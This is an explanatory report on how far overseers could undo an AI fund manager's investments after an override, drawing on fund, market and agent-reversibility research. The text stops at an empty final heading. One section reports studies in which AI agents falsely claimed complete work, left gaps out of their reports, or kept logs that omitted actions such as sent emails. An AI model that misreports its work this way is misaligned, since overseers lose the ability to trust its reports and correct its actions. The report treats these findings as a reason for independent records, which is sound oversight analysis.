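# Irreversible investment as a limit on correcting an AI fund manager

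## What overriding an AI fund manager does and does not undo

A public fund is a pool of money that a state owns and invests for its citizens. An AI manager is an AI system with authority to invest that money without human approval of each decision. No public fund appears to have one yet. If one did, its overseers (the people or bodies with legal power to stop, replace or countermand the AI manager) could issue an override, an order that replaces one of its decisions from then on. An override would not undo what the AI manager had already done. The fund would still have to find buyers for the shares the AI manager had bought, a half-built plant would sell for much less than it cost, and firms with signed contracts would expect payment.

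Nobody has tried overriding an AI fund manager, so the evidence comes from funds, central banks and companies run by people. Any conclusion drawn from it about an AI manager is an inference.

### Public funds and universal owners

The best-known public funds are sovereign wealth funds. They mainly hold and invest government savings for the current and future needs of citizens, under laws that fix how money comes in and when it may go out, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). Alaska's Permanent Fund, which holds about 91 billion dollars of oil wealth, has paid residents a dividend since 1982. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is far bigger. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or more than 2 trillion dollars, at the end of September 2026, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026).

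*The fund in brief*, from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), sets out a clear chain of command for Norway's fund. Parliament passes the law, the Ministry of Finance issues guidelines, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages the money through NBIM, its investment arm. If an AI managed a fund like this, the parliament, ministry and central bank would oversee it. Norway's overseers give NBIM rather little discretion. A Norwegian government white paper attributes about 97 percent of the fund's value to the capital paid in and the return on a benchmark index, a list of securities that the ministry chooses and measures the fund against. If the overseers dislike a departure from the index, they can tell the managers to go back to it.

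A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that it owns a share of nearly the whole economy. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) traces the idea to Monks and Minow and to a later paper by Hawley and Williams, who held that such an investor bears the cost of any economic inefficiency and gains from any improvement. Suppose it holds both oil companies and food companies. If the oil companies' emissions damage harvests, the universal owner loses money on its food shares, so it may gain overall by making the oil companies cut emissions, even at a loss to them. Gosling questions whether, in practice, investors have the power to act on this incentive and whether doing so would improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns. On climate change, he finds their power extremely limited.

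Norway's fund is a universal owner in that it holds a little of almost everything. According to NBIM, it owns almost 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies, spread across about 7,200 companies, all outside Norway. A fund that owned most of one economy's productive capital would differ in several ways, each of which would make correction harder.

The more of a market a fund owns, the fewer possible buyers there are for its shares. If Norway's fund sold a tenth of its shares, all other shareholders together would have to increase their holdings by about 0.15 percent. If a fund with 70 percent of an economy's shares sold a tenth of them, the owners of the remaining 30 percent would have to increase theirs by about 23 percent, unless foreigners bought some. According to Observer, Norges Bank warned the ministry in September 2026 that the size of Norway's fund already severely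 limits rapid selling in a crisis, although the economist Otaviano Canuto told Observer that the fund, trading gradually, is more of a price-taker than a price-maker.

Only 114 billion of the fund's roughly 21,000 billion kroner, about half a percent, is in unlisted renewable energy infrastructure, according to Tveitdal (2026) in *Oljefondets «far» vil investere mindre i USA og mer i klima*. Almost everything else is in exchange-traded securities or buildings that somebody else could rent. A fund that was a majority owner would decide, directly or through the boards it elects, which plants get built. Gosling's doubt about investors' power would carry much less weight for such a fund, and its mistakes would be correspondingly larger. Its overseers also could not simply return it to the index, because its own decisions would largely determine what the index contained.

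A fund can be very large relative to its home country without its mistakes changing that country's physical economy. Dagens PS's *Förslaget* puts the Norwegian fund at four times the size of Norway's economy, but all of the money is invested abroad, so a bad decision costs Norwegians savings and leaves their own factories and power stations unchanged.

### Three things "correcting" can mean

When people say that overseers can correct an AI manager, they may mean that the overseers can stop it from making further decisions. They may also mean reversal, which is acting after an override to undo the effects of earlier decisions, such as by selling what the manager bought, buying back what it sold, or closing what it built. Or they may mean restoration, which is bringing about the world that would have existed had the manager never acted. Correctability is the degree to which overseers can change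 both what the manager will do and what it has already done, so it is easy to overstate it by showing only that they can stop the manager.

Norway's fund is an example of overriding a fund manager, though its managers are human. In 2025 it sold its holding in Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, under its ethical rules because the company's bulldozers were used in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration objected. Some weeks later the Norwegian parliament suspended ethical divestments until a commission had reviewed the rules, according to HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, explained that the fund might otherwise have had to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to Dagens PS. The suspension worked as a stop, and Amazon was still among the fund's ten largest holdings in 2026.

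The suspension applied only to future sales, though, and the fund had already made others. In the second half of 2025 it sold about half of its Israeli shares, partly over some companies' links to the war and to the occupied territories and partly in what it called a reorganisation of the portfolio. Globes' *אחת המשקיעות הגדולות בעולם חשפה כלי חדש לאיתור סיכונים* reports that leading Israeli indices have risen by more than 30 percent since the sale, and puts the missed gain at over a quarter of a billion dollars in little more than half a year. Suspending further divestments did not reverse that sale. The fund could buy the shares back, but only at the new price and by a separate decision. Restoring the earlier situation was harder still, because the quarrel with Washington had already taken place, and investors elsewhere who follow Norway's lead on ethics had seen the sales and could draw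 their own conclusions.

The missed gain is a newspaper's estimate. Because the suspension was not an attempt at reversal, the case cannot show how well a reversal would have gone. The case is also mild, since listed shares are among the easiest assets to buy back. If an AI manager had spent the same money on building a steelworks, a rival firm might have dropped its own plans on hearing of it. Overseers could close the steelworks, but they could not know with certainty what the rival would have built, so they could not confirm a full restoration even if they achieved one. The useful measurements therefore concern reversal rather than restoration.

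### Reversal cost and recovery share

Let *K* be the money committed to a decision and *R* the money that the fund recovers or saves by undoing it. Then

reversal cost = *K* − *R*

recovery share = *R* / *K*

A recovery share of 100 percent means the fund gets everything back, and zero means it gets nothing. For a block of shares, *R* is what the sale brings in. For a plant, *R* is the money not yet spent, plus the salvage value (what the assets are worth when sold or moved to another use), minus any termination payments owed to contractors for ending their contracts early. The figures below are invented, in billions, and assume that share prices move only because of the fund's own selling.

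| Decision undone | Committed | Recovered or saved | Recovery share | Reversal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, sold over two years at 4% below the starting price | 10 | 9.6 | 96% | 0.4 |
| The same shares, sold within a month at 20% below | 10 | 8.0 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Plant, stopped with 2 spent (8 unspent + 0.5 salvage − 0.5 termination) | 10 | 8.0 | 80% | 2.0 |
| The same plant, stopped with 8 spent (2 unspent + 1.5 salvage − 0.5 termination) | 10 | 3.0 | 30% | 7.0 |

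Both the shares and the plant are partly reversible, and the recovery share of each depends on time. The overseers get back more from the shares if they can take longer to sell them. They get back less from the plant the longer they wait to stop construction, because every month of building turns money they could have saved into concrete they cannot sell. A recovery share therefore means little without the date when the overseers step in and the date by which they want to be out. It would also follow that overseers who reject a mixed portfolio should halt construction first and sell the shares slowly.

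The formulas need some care when prices have moved for other reasons. If the fund had sold the Israeli shares for 100 and they now cost 130, the proceeds would buy back 77 percent of them, ignoring whatever the money presumably earned in between. The missing 23 percent comes entirely from the market's rise, not from the buying itself. The cost of the reversal itself is the difference between the money overseers pay or receive and the market price just before they begin to trade. This difference, which their own trading causes, is the price impact. The cost of the original decision to the public also includes the market's movement. With volatile shares the two measures can differ in sign, so a fund may sell a rejected holding at a profit and still suffer a price impact.

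A universal owner also has to consider gains and losses elsewhere in the economy, which a smaller investor can ignore. Suppose it sells machinery worth 3 billion for 1 billion to a company it owns 80 percent of. The sale shows a loss of 2 billion, but 1.6 billion of that comes back to the fund through its stake in the buyer. The recovery share, measured one project at a time, may therefore make the fund's position look worse than it is. It may also look better than the country's position, since the formula leaves out uncompensated losses to workers, suppliers and towns. A fund that holds most of an economy on behalf of the people who live in it should count those losses too.

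### How much AI systems decide in public funds today

Norway's fund is probably the most open about its plans. According to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026), its officials said in March 2026 that it would eventually let AI systems make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still make errors. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, said that staff would at some stage trust an agent with some decisions and "just monitor what it does", in Geo News's (2026) version of the report. The chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said that, as an exception, the fund already uses AI to analyse when to trade, which lowers its transaction costs.

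Later reports are consistent with this. Tangen (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, told parliament in May that all 680 employees use AI daily as a tool, not as a replacement for people. King (2026), in *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund*, reports that an NBIM engineer described an agentic system in June, meaning one that carries out several steps of work on its own. The system screens about 7,000 companies for risks such as supply-chain trouble and passes its findings to human analysts. As of late November 2026, there was no sign that the fund had gone beyond these uses.

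The wider industry seems cautious too. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that human traders think AI agents that trade are far off, partly because they fear rogue agents. In October the Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, published final guidance on AI. It asks firms to define the conditions under which an agent must seek human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), and cautions that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A low recovery share would be a natural condition to include.

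Funds large enough to raise the problem are so far only proposals. Schena recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a US bill in 2026 to give the public a share of AI wealth, that about seven in ten respondents to a June survey favoured making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, and that Vice President JD Vance indicated support for government ownership of AI shares. *Lead, Own, Share* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025) discusses designs ranging from minority stakes to majority control. As described, these plans concern who should own the wealth, and none puts an AI system in charge of investing it. A fund that did both would combine two separate trends, neither of which has gone very far.

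### Three answers to test

Whether an override after the fact is enough depends on the recovery shares. If they are high for most of what an AI manager would do, the overseers can stop it, sell what they dislike gradually and write off the rest, with losses that are small relative to the fund. There is then little need for anything more elaborate. The Bank of Japan is selling its stocks in very small instalments, which makes it a good case for testing how slow such sales have to be.

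The opposing view is that reversibility must be built in before money is committed, because by the time anyone objects, the money has been spent on construction or is owed to a contractor. The cancelled contracts at NEOM, Saudi Arabia's desert city project, seem to suggest this. The usual method is staged commitment, which releases money in parts, each after a review at which the overseers may stop. The case for this approach depends on little of the money being recoverable once spent, and on overseers noticing the mistake at a review rather than years after the last one.

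One worry about both is that too much reversibility costs more than it saves. A builder who knows that the client may cancel after every stage will charge for the risk or will not bid. A fund that buys only what it can sell within a month will own no power stations, and if it holds most of the economy's capital, perhaps nobody else can afford to build them. How serious this is depends on what kind of decision the overseers want to be able to undo. A right to cancel might be well worth its price for a new industrial city but a waste of money for listed shares, which the fund can sell anyway.

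## Sorting past decisions by what it takes to undo them

Once an override has stopped the AI manager, the overseers' first task is to list what it has already done and sort the list by what it would take to undo each item. Otherwise they cannot tell which decisions are losing value while they deliberate, or whose agreement they need. In 2026 several groups of researchers sorted the actions of AI agents in a similar way. Those agents edited files and booked travel, so applying the results to capital investment is an inference.

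### Reversibility classes for AI agents

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a default rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What undoing takes | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changed nothing outside | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
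| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

Exact restoration (R1) has three conditions, and a backup meets only the first. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

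Waghmare and Sufi also tested some undo procedures, and the simple ones often failed once someone else had worked on the same material. In one test, an agent edited a text file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. In all four files they tried, this removed both the agent's edit and the second writer's work. A procedure that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept the later work, but it left the file unchanged when the agent and the second writer had changed the same line.

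In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with that row. This returned the database to exactly its original state, so a before-and-after comparison would not have revealed the loss. In a test with Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, the undo command removed the most recent version, which was a colleague's, and left the agent's in place. The researchers picked these cases to probe for failures and ran each on two or four small samples, so the tests do not show how often undoing fails in practice.

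Assigning the classes is also difficult, and the first draft of an inventory may make decisions look easier to undo than they are. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft labels for software tools, agreed with 75 and relabeled 67 as harder to undo. Only one of the 31 tools in the draft's R1 class stayed there. This was not an independent check, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

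Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes and add a measure for a whole task:

reversibility ratio = tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse / all tools available for the task

A ratio of 1 means the agent can undo any action it can take. If it has taken an action that has no exact inverse and conflicts with new instructions, no algorithm can avoid the cost of making up for it. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the classes, but it means overseers cannot avoid reversal cost by appointing a cleverer manager.

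In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, researchers tested how much work an AI agent should undo when its instructions change midway through a task such as planning an event. When the agent went back only to the first step that conflicted with the new instructions, its results scored 3.07 out of 5 for fitting them. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17, which is not a meaningful difference, and discarded about 11 finished steps per run instead of about one. Agents that had the new instructions from the start did better than both, scoring 3.79. By the same reasoning, overseers who object to only part of a portfolio should probably leave the rest alone.

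The ratio has a serious flaw for a fund because it depends on the number of tools, not the amount of money committed. Suppose an AI manager has ten tools, of which eight read data or draft orders, one buys shares and one signs construction contracts. Its ratio is at least 80 percent even if it has used the other two to invest the entire fund. The recovery share avoids this problem by weighting each decision by the money committed.

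### Judging an undo by its consequences

An undo command can succeed while the harm continues. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that designers should describe the consequences of undoing an action as well as the command that does it. If an agent publishes a faulty program, restoring the old file does not remove the copies that people have downloaded. Where recovery is impossible, they want designers to say so and to require stronger checks before the agent acts.

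Few designers seem to have reached that point. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described a record of what the agent did, 4 an independent check on it, and only 2 a way to recover from its mistakes. One person classified the documents, and companies may have recovery methods they do not publish. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works offered a way to roll actions back.

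Some actions can also be undone only if someone prepares beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of deleting a database, which destroys the information needed to rebuild it. Its system therefore saves a copy first. It also delays actions that can't be reversed, such as payments, until other agents finish any conflicting work. Similarly, an investor could negotiate the right to sell an asset back before buying it, and overseers could make this one of the limits they set in advance.

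### From files to capital

Few of an investor's actions would count as R1. The fund's accounts record the earlier state well enough, but undoing a purchase requires a buyer for the asset, and other people have usually seen the purchase and may have acted on it. The closest case is an order that nobody has yet filled or noticed.

The table below sorts an AI manager's decisions by what it would take to reverse them. The entries are based on how these assets ordinarily work, not on a test, and particular contracts or laws could change any of them.

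| Decision | Who else must consent | Time to reverse | What comes back | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order not yet executed | Nobody, if the cancellation arrives in time | Seconds to minutes | All the unspent money | Any part already executed, and trades by people who saw the order |
| Listed shares | Buyers, at a price they accept | Days for a small holding, years for a very large one | The market price less the price impact | Votes the fund cast as owner, and price changes others traded on |
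| Private stakes and loans | A buyer, and often the company, its other owners or the borrower | Months to years, or until the loan falls due | A negotiated price, or repayments | Whatever the company did with the money |
| Signed contracts | The contractor, unless the contract lets the fund withdraw | Weeks, or years if the dispute goes to court | The unpaid price less any termination payment | Staff hired, materials ordered, and caution in later bids |
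| Physical projects | Nobody to halt work, but a buyer for the assets and perhaps authorities for demolition | Days to halt, often years to sell or clear | The unspent money plus salvage value, less termination payments | The structure, the altered site and local job losses |
| Other people's responses | Everyone who responded | Unknown, possibly never | Usually nothing | Rivals' abandoned plans, moved workers, new firms nearby |

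The class of an asset depends partly on who owns it. A small investor can use the market's ordinary trading to estimate what it will cost to sell its shares, so the sale fits R2 fairly well. A fund that owns most of the market may not know the cost until it finds out who is willing to buy, so its sale looks more like R3.

Decisions also change class over time. An order becomes a shareholding within seconds, and a contract becomes a building as the contractor works. The inventory therefore needs a date, just as a recovery share does, and the overseers should tell contractors to pause while the inventory is being compiled.

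Later work can cause trouble here too, as it did in the file tests. Suppose a supplier opens a workshop next to a factory that the AI manager built. Closing the factory and clearing the site might return the land to its earlier state, but it would also destroy the supplier's business. The overseers could compensate the supplier or look for a buyer who would keep the factory open. Either way, they would need to know that the workshop exists, and the fund's own accounts wouldn't list it.

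### An invented fund

This invented example recurs in the rest of the report. A public fund owns 60 percent of a listed market worth 8 trillion, so its shares are worth 4.8 trillion and everyone else's are worth 3.2 trillion. The overseers reject everything in this table.

| AI manager's decision | Amount, billions | Position at the override |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 200 | Bought and paid for, and included in the fund's 60 percent |
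| Plant | 200 | Money spent, plant unfinished |
| Contracts for the work that would finish the plant | 100 | Signed, nothing yet paid |
| Total committed | 500 | |

To keep the example small, the AI manager has no orders outstanding and holds no private stakes or loans.

The rejected shares are 2.5 percent of the market, but the other shareholders would have to increase their holdings by 6.25 percent to buy them all. If they paid the full 200 billion, and the contractors accepted the cancellation of their 100 billion of work without charge, the overseers would recover or save 300 of the 500 billion, a recovery share of 60 percent. A lower share price or a termination payment would reduce that figure, and reselling parts of the plant would raise it.

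The plant and the contracts have separate lines because undoing them requires different people's consent, but they belong to one project. Cancelling the contracts leaves the plant unfinished, which may lower its sale price. The overseers should also add a line for other people's responses. The AI manager spent nothing on those, so there is no figure to enter, but omitting the line would amount to entering zero.

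### Counting a cancelled order as a restored state

Cancelling an order does not reverse the sales already made under it. On 2 May 2022, a trader at the London arm of the American bank Citigroup meant to sell shares worth 58 million dollars but entered 444 billion instead, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank regulator, fined the firm. Controls blocked part of this, but Citi's trading system still generated orders for 196 billion. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled about 15 minutes later, by which time Citi had sold shares worth 1.4 billion.

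More than 99 percent of the orders, by value, never went through. Fortune (2024) reported that the error still cost the bank 48 million dollars and set off a brief selloff in which major European indices fell by more than 4 percent. The regulator says only that the sales coincided with the fall. Cancelling the remaining orders did not by itself compensate people who had sold their own shares during the dip.

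If the invented fund's AI manager had also ordered shares worth 50 billion, and the overseers had cancelled the order after 1 billion had gone through, the inventory should list 49 billion as cancelled and add 1 billion to the shares to be sold. It should also note any sharp price movement between the order and the cancellation.

An agent sometimes does not know whether its order went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by cutting off the confirmation after they had made a change in another system, such as a payment. The agents, which ran on two small open-weight models, completed 83.5 percent of tasks under normal conditions. They recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7 percent of the tasks they could normally complete. When agents simply tried again, 53.3 percent of trials ended with a duplicate, such as a customer charged twice. The duplicates disappeared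 where the receiving system could recognise a repeated request. Larger models may do better, but overseers who find an order whose status is uncertain should ask the broker before they cancel it, repeat it or sell what they think it bought.

### Relying on the manager's own records

The inventory needs more than the AI manager's reports, though they are an obvious place to start. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files and explain how much they had covered. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those runs, its final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Nobody had told the agents to conceal anything. Those that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as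 often as agents that had opened every file.

A log of the agent's actions is better evidence than its report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plan and report, which it writes as text, from the log, which lists the commands it executed. But logs can be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a log may show that an agent queried a database without showing the query or the result. If the agent writes the log itself, the same log can also fit two different histories. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's log listed three emails but the independent mail gateway showed four.

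Even a confirmation from the system the agent was using can mislead. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, looked at 1,074 test episodes in which an agent had declared its task done. In 393 of them, the agent had entered a wrong value, and the confirmation in its records showed only that the entry had gone through.

Overseers would therefore want to build the inventory from records that the AI manager cannot write. This should be fairly easy for listed shares, because brokers and custodians (the institutions that hold securities for investors) keep their own accounts. Contracts are more worrying, because an AI manager might have assured a supplier by email of further orders without recording this in its log. In the invented example, the overseers should ask every contractor for its copies of contracts and emails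 before accepting that 100 billion is all the fund has promised.

They also have to decide what to tell whoever carries out the reversal, which may be another AI. Pakhomov and colleagues gave a second model unfinished tasks that contained an error. The model got 66 percent of the next items right when it had a truthful note that identified the error and gave the right value, compared with 51 percent when it had an empty note of the same length. In another version, they left the error in place but changed the record to show that the first agent had entered the right value. The model then scored 44 percent, compared with 50 percent with the original record. A replacement manager would probably do better with a record that shows its predecessor's mistakes and marks which still need undoing.

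## Selling shares back: price falls and time

The invented fund's 200 billion of rejected shares should be the easiest item in its inventory to reverse, but selling them lowers the price. Before selling, the overseers have to estimate how far the price will fall and how much of that fall they could avoid by selling slowly.

### Why a large sale moves the price

Investors disagree about what a share is worth. Some would pay 100, others only 99 or 97. Someone selling a few shares can sell them all at 100 and leave the price almost unchanged, but someone selling many runs out of buyers at 100 and has to sell the rest at 99, then 97.

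*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2022) builds a theory in which most potential buyers have placed no order and intend to buy only if the price gets low enough. In the days and weeks after a sale, they revise their intentions, usually towards the current price, because nobody knows precisely what a company is worth. An investor who would have paid 99 last month sees a price of 97 and wonders whether 99 was too much. Part of the price fall therefore lasts, and the rest fades after the selling stops.

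Announcing why they were selling would probably save the overseers little. It would avoid most of the price impact if large sales lowered prices only because other investors suspected that the seller had bad news, which is the more traditional explanation. The evidence suggests that this is not the only cause. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify who made each trade. When the researchers shuffled the traders' identities, so that each supposed large order was really a collection of unrelated trades, these artificial orders moved prices as much as the real ones. Bouchaud reports a similar result from random trades that CFM, the hedge fund where he works, made as an experiment in 2010 and 2011. An announcement could even lower the price further if the reason was that the AI manager had misjudged the companies.

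Investors normally split a large order into small pieces. The average price fall by the end of the order then roughly follows the square-root law:

price fall = *Y* × σ × √(*Q* / *V*)

Here *Q* is the amount sold, *V* is all trading in the share over the same period, σ is the share's volatility (the typical size of its price movements) over that period, and *Y* is a number near 0.5 for US shares. Suppose a company is worth 100 billion, 0.5 billion worth of its shares trade each day, and the price typically moves 2.5 percent a day. An investor who sells 0.5 billion worth over ten days, a tenth of all trading, lowers the price by about 1.25 percent. Selling a quarter as much over the same ten days would lower the price by half as much.

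This pattern has turned up in many markets. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) surveyed the whole Tokyo exchange and also lists earlier studies of American, Spanish and London shares. The exponents in those studies range from 0.5, an exact square root, to 0.7. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. That test is somewhat weaker because the large orders had to be pieced together from anonymous data.

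Under this formula, selling more slowly does not reduce the impact. If the investor takes twice as long, *V* doubles, but σ also rises by a factor of about √2 because the price moves further over the longer period, and the two changes cancel. Selling the 0.5 billion over five days or ten therefore gives the same 1.25 percent impact. Slower selling does allow the temporary part of the impact to fade before the next shares go on sale. In Bouchaud's theory, the lasting part is proportional to the amount sold and does not depend on the speed. Buying shares and then selling them back also always costs money in this theory, even if nothing else has moved the price.

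The law applies only to orders that are small compared with the trading around them, and Bouchaud notes that data on larger orders are scarce. A sale of 200 billion by the owner of most of the market is well outside that range, so the overseers need a measure of the lasting effect.

### Multipliers of 1 and 5

The multiplier is the percentage change in price divided by the percentage of the market sold. With a multiplier of 1, selling 1 percent of a company's shares lowers their price by 1 percent.

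Bouchaud derives a value for single companies from the lasting part of the impact:

multiplier = ½ × daily volatility × (market value / daily trading) / √(memory time in days)

The memory time is how long investors stick to their earlier idea of a fair price. The longer they do, the more firmly they resist a fall. Bouchaud uses a volatility of 2.5 percent, a market value 200 times daily trading and a memory time of 20 trading days, and gives the result as about 1, but the formula as printed gives 0.56 with these inputs. The difference hardly matters, because his argument concerns the order of magnitude and the 20 days are only a plausible guess. A variant of the formula gave an average of 0.76 across 950 US companies.

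The effect seems to be much larger when money leaves shares altogether. Gabaix and Koijen (2020) estimated in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* that each dollar put into the US stock market raises its total value by about 5 dollars. They attribute this to households investing mostly through institutions with fairly rigid rules about how much to hold in shares. Someone who sells one company's shares to buy another's can trade with people who want the opposite swap, but someone who sells for cash has to find an investor willing to hold more shares overall, and few can under these rules.

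A simple example shows how the figure of 5 could arise. Suppose a single fund owns all the shares, worth 80, and has 20 in bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80 percent in shares. Savers withdraw 1 in bonds. The remaining 19 in bonds must be 20 percent of the fund, so the shares must be worth 76. The fund tries to sell some, but there are no other buyers, so the price falls until the shares are worth 76. A withdrawal of 1 percent of the fund has lowered share prices by 5 percent.

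Gabaix and Koijen kept the estimate of 5 in their December 2023 revision, but economists still disagree about it. *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026), which examines the statistical method behind the estimate, calls the size of the multiplier controversial. Standard economic models imply a multiplier of only 0.05 to 0.1, although most measurements of investors' demand suggest a larger effect. Koijen (2022), in *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets*, gives the example of a sovereign wealth fund buying 10 percent of the US stock market. The standard models would predict a price rise of less than 1 percent, while a multiplier of 5 would make it 50 percent.

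Bouchaud accepts the higher figure for the market as a whole but suspects that the multiplier is much smaller over more than five years than over months. He adds that this would be very hard to measure. So the price impact of a sale may eventually fade even where it is permanent in his formula.

Which figure applies depends partly on what overseers do with the money from the sale. If they sell the rejected shares and buy shares in other companies in the same market, the figure near 1 is the better estimate. If they move the money into bonds or spend it, the better estimate is closer to 5.

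### The Bank of Japan's very slow sale

The Bank of Japan began buying exchange-traded funds (ETFs) in December 2010 to help end deflation. An ETF usually holds all the shares in an index, and its own units trade like shares. 오 reports in *BOJ, 보유 ETF 매각 속도 2.6배로...처분 완료까지 43년* that the bank raised its purchases to 1 trillion yen a year in 2013 and 6 trillion in 2016. It stopped buying in March 2024. By September 2025 it held ETFs that had cost about 37 trillion yen and were worth about 83 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Bank of Japan says sales of its ETF holdings to start*. The holdings made up roughly 7 percent of the Japanese stock market.

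On 19 September 2025 the bank's board voted unanimously to start selling 330 billion yen a year at book value (what the bank had paid), or about 620 billion at market prices, which was about 0.05 percent of all trading. 中村 (2025), in *日本銀行が ETF・J-REIT の市場売却を決定*, lists the bank's principles as getting a fair price and, as far as possible, avoiding losses and market disturbance. The governor, Kazuo Ueda, acknowledged that the sale would take more than 100 years at that pace.

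Investors had not expected the decision. The Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known share index, hit a record that morning, then fell by as much as 1.8 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Japan stocks fall on ETF plan* (2025). It closed down 0.57 percent, The Japan Times reported. A year of planned sales came to about 0.06 percent of the market, which even at a multiplier of 5 would lower prices by only about 0.3 percent. Investors may have worried about later or faster sales. They may also have been reacting to interest rates, because two board members voted that day to raise them.

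The bank copied the pace from an earlier sale. In two periods between 2002 and 2010, it had bought shares from Japanese banks to protect those banks from falling prices. At its peak, this holding had cost about 2 trillion yen. 中村 describes the sale, which began in October 2007, stopped a year later in the global financial crisis and did not resume until April 2016. The bank sold its shares in every company at roughly the same rate, limited how many shares of each it sold per day, and was to pause whenever the market fell sharply. Kihara (2025), in *BOJ completes sale of stock holdings, market focus shifts to ETFs*, reports that the balance reached zero on 10 July 2025, several months before the bank's deadline.

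The bank made about 3.5 trillion yen on those shares, including dividends. That profit is a poor guide to price impact, since the bank had bought the shares cheaply during crises and held them for years. The interruption is more instructive for overseers, who would also find it hardest to sell during a crisis. They might well reject an AI manager's decisions at such a time, because the crisis has exposed the flaws in them.

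The Bank of Japan began selling its ETFs on 19 January 2026, and in the first days its holding fell by only 5.3 billion yen at book value, according to Jiji Press' *BOJ Begins Unloading ETFs in Jan* (2026). Makoto Hamaguchi, policy chief of the opposition Democratic Party for the People, called for faster sales, arguing that they could pay for a 3-percentage-point cut in the food tax. The bank refused and said it had fully addressed the matter the year before, according to Central Banking's *BoJ rejects opposition’s call for faster ETF selloff*.

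The bank later sped up its sales, though apparently not for that reason. On 30 October 2026 the board voted to raise sales to 860 billion yen a year at book value, starting in January 2027, as Gehrke (2026) reports in *BOJ Holds Policy Rate at 1.25%, Doubles Down on Balance Sheet Unwinding*. The vote was again unanimous. The new pace is worth about 2.46 trillion yen at market prices, or 0.1 percent of trading, and shortens the estimated sale from 112 years to 43. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of Japan Raises ETF Sales Pace* (2026), the bank said that trading in the market had grown and that its sales had caused no significant disruption. It kept the right to pause sales. According to 金融界's *日本央行意外加速抛售ETF，股市为何反而解读为正面信号？* (2026), the Nikkei closed down 2.44 percent that day but had already fallen as much as 3 percent in the morning amid a worldwide sell-off of technology shares. The day's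 fall is therefore weak evidence of how the announcement affected prices.

The Japanese experience is good evidence that a public body can sell at 0.05 percent of trading without disturbing the market, but it does not show that anyone needs to sell so slowly. The square-root law implies that selling 0.05 percent of a day's trading moves the price by roughly 1 percent of its usual daily movement, while selling 5 percent moves it by roughly 11 percent of that movement. Most investors would not notice the larger effect on any one day, although the lasting part of each fall would add up over months.

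Japanese shares may react more strongly to the bank than these figures suggest. In 2021 the bank switched its purchases from Nikkei funds to funds that follow the Topix, a broader index. Tandon (2025), in *The Bank of Japan Prunes Its Portfolio*, attributes a 6 percent fall in the Nikkei over the next four trading sessions to this switch. The bank sold nothing then. Other news may have contributed to the fall, but overseers should expect investors to react when a policy change is announced, before the first sale.

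Selling a holding very slowly can also fail to reduce its value for years. 塩村 (2025), in *日銀の ETF 売却とスチュワードシップ責任*, notes that the Bank of Japan's ETFs may gain value faster than the bank sells them, and estimates the Topix's underlying growth at about 4 percent a year. If prices rose at that rate and the bank sold an equal number of units every year for 43 years, the value of its remaining ETFs would rise for about 17 years and peak about 18 percent above the starting level. If overseers sold a rejected holding at this pace and its price grew at the same rate, it would be worth more after a decade than when they began selling.

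### Ways out that need fewer buyers

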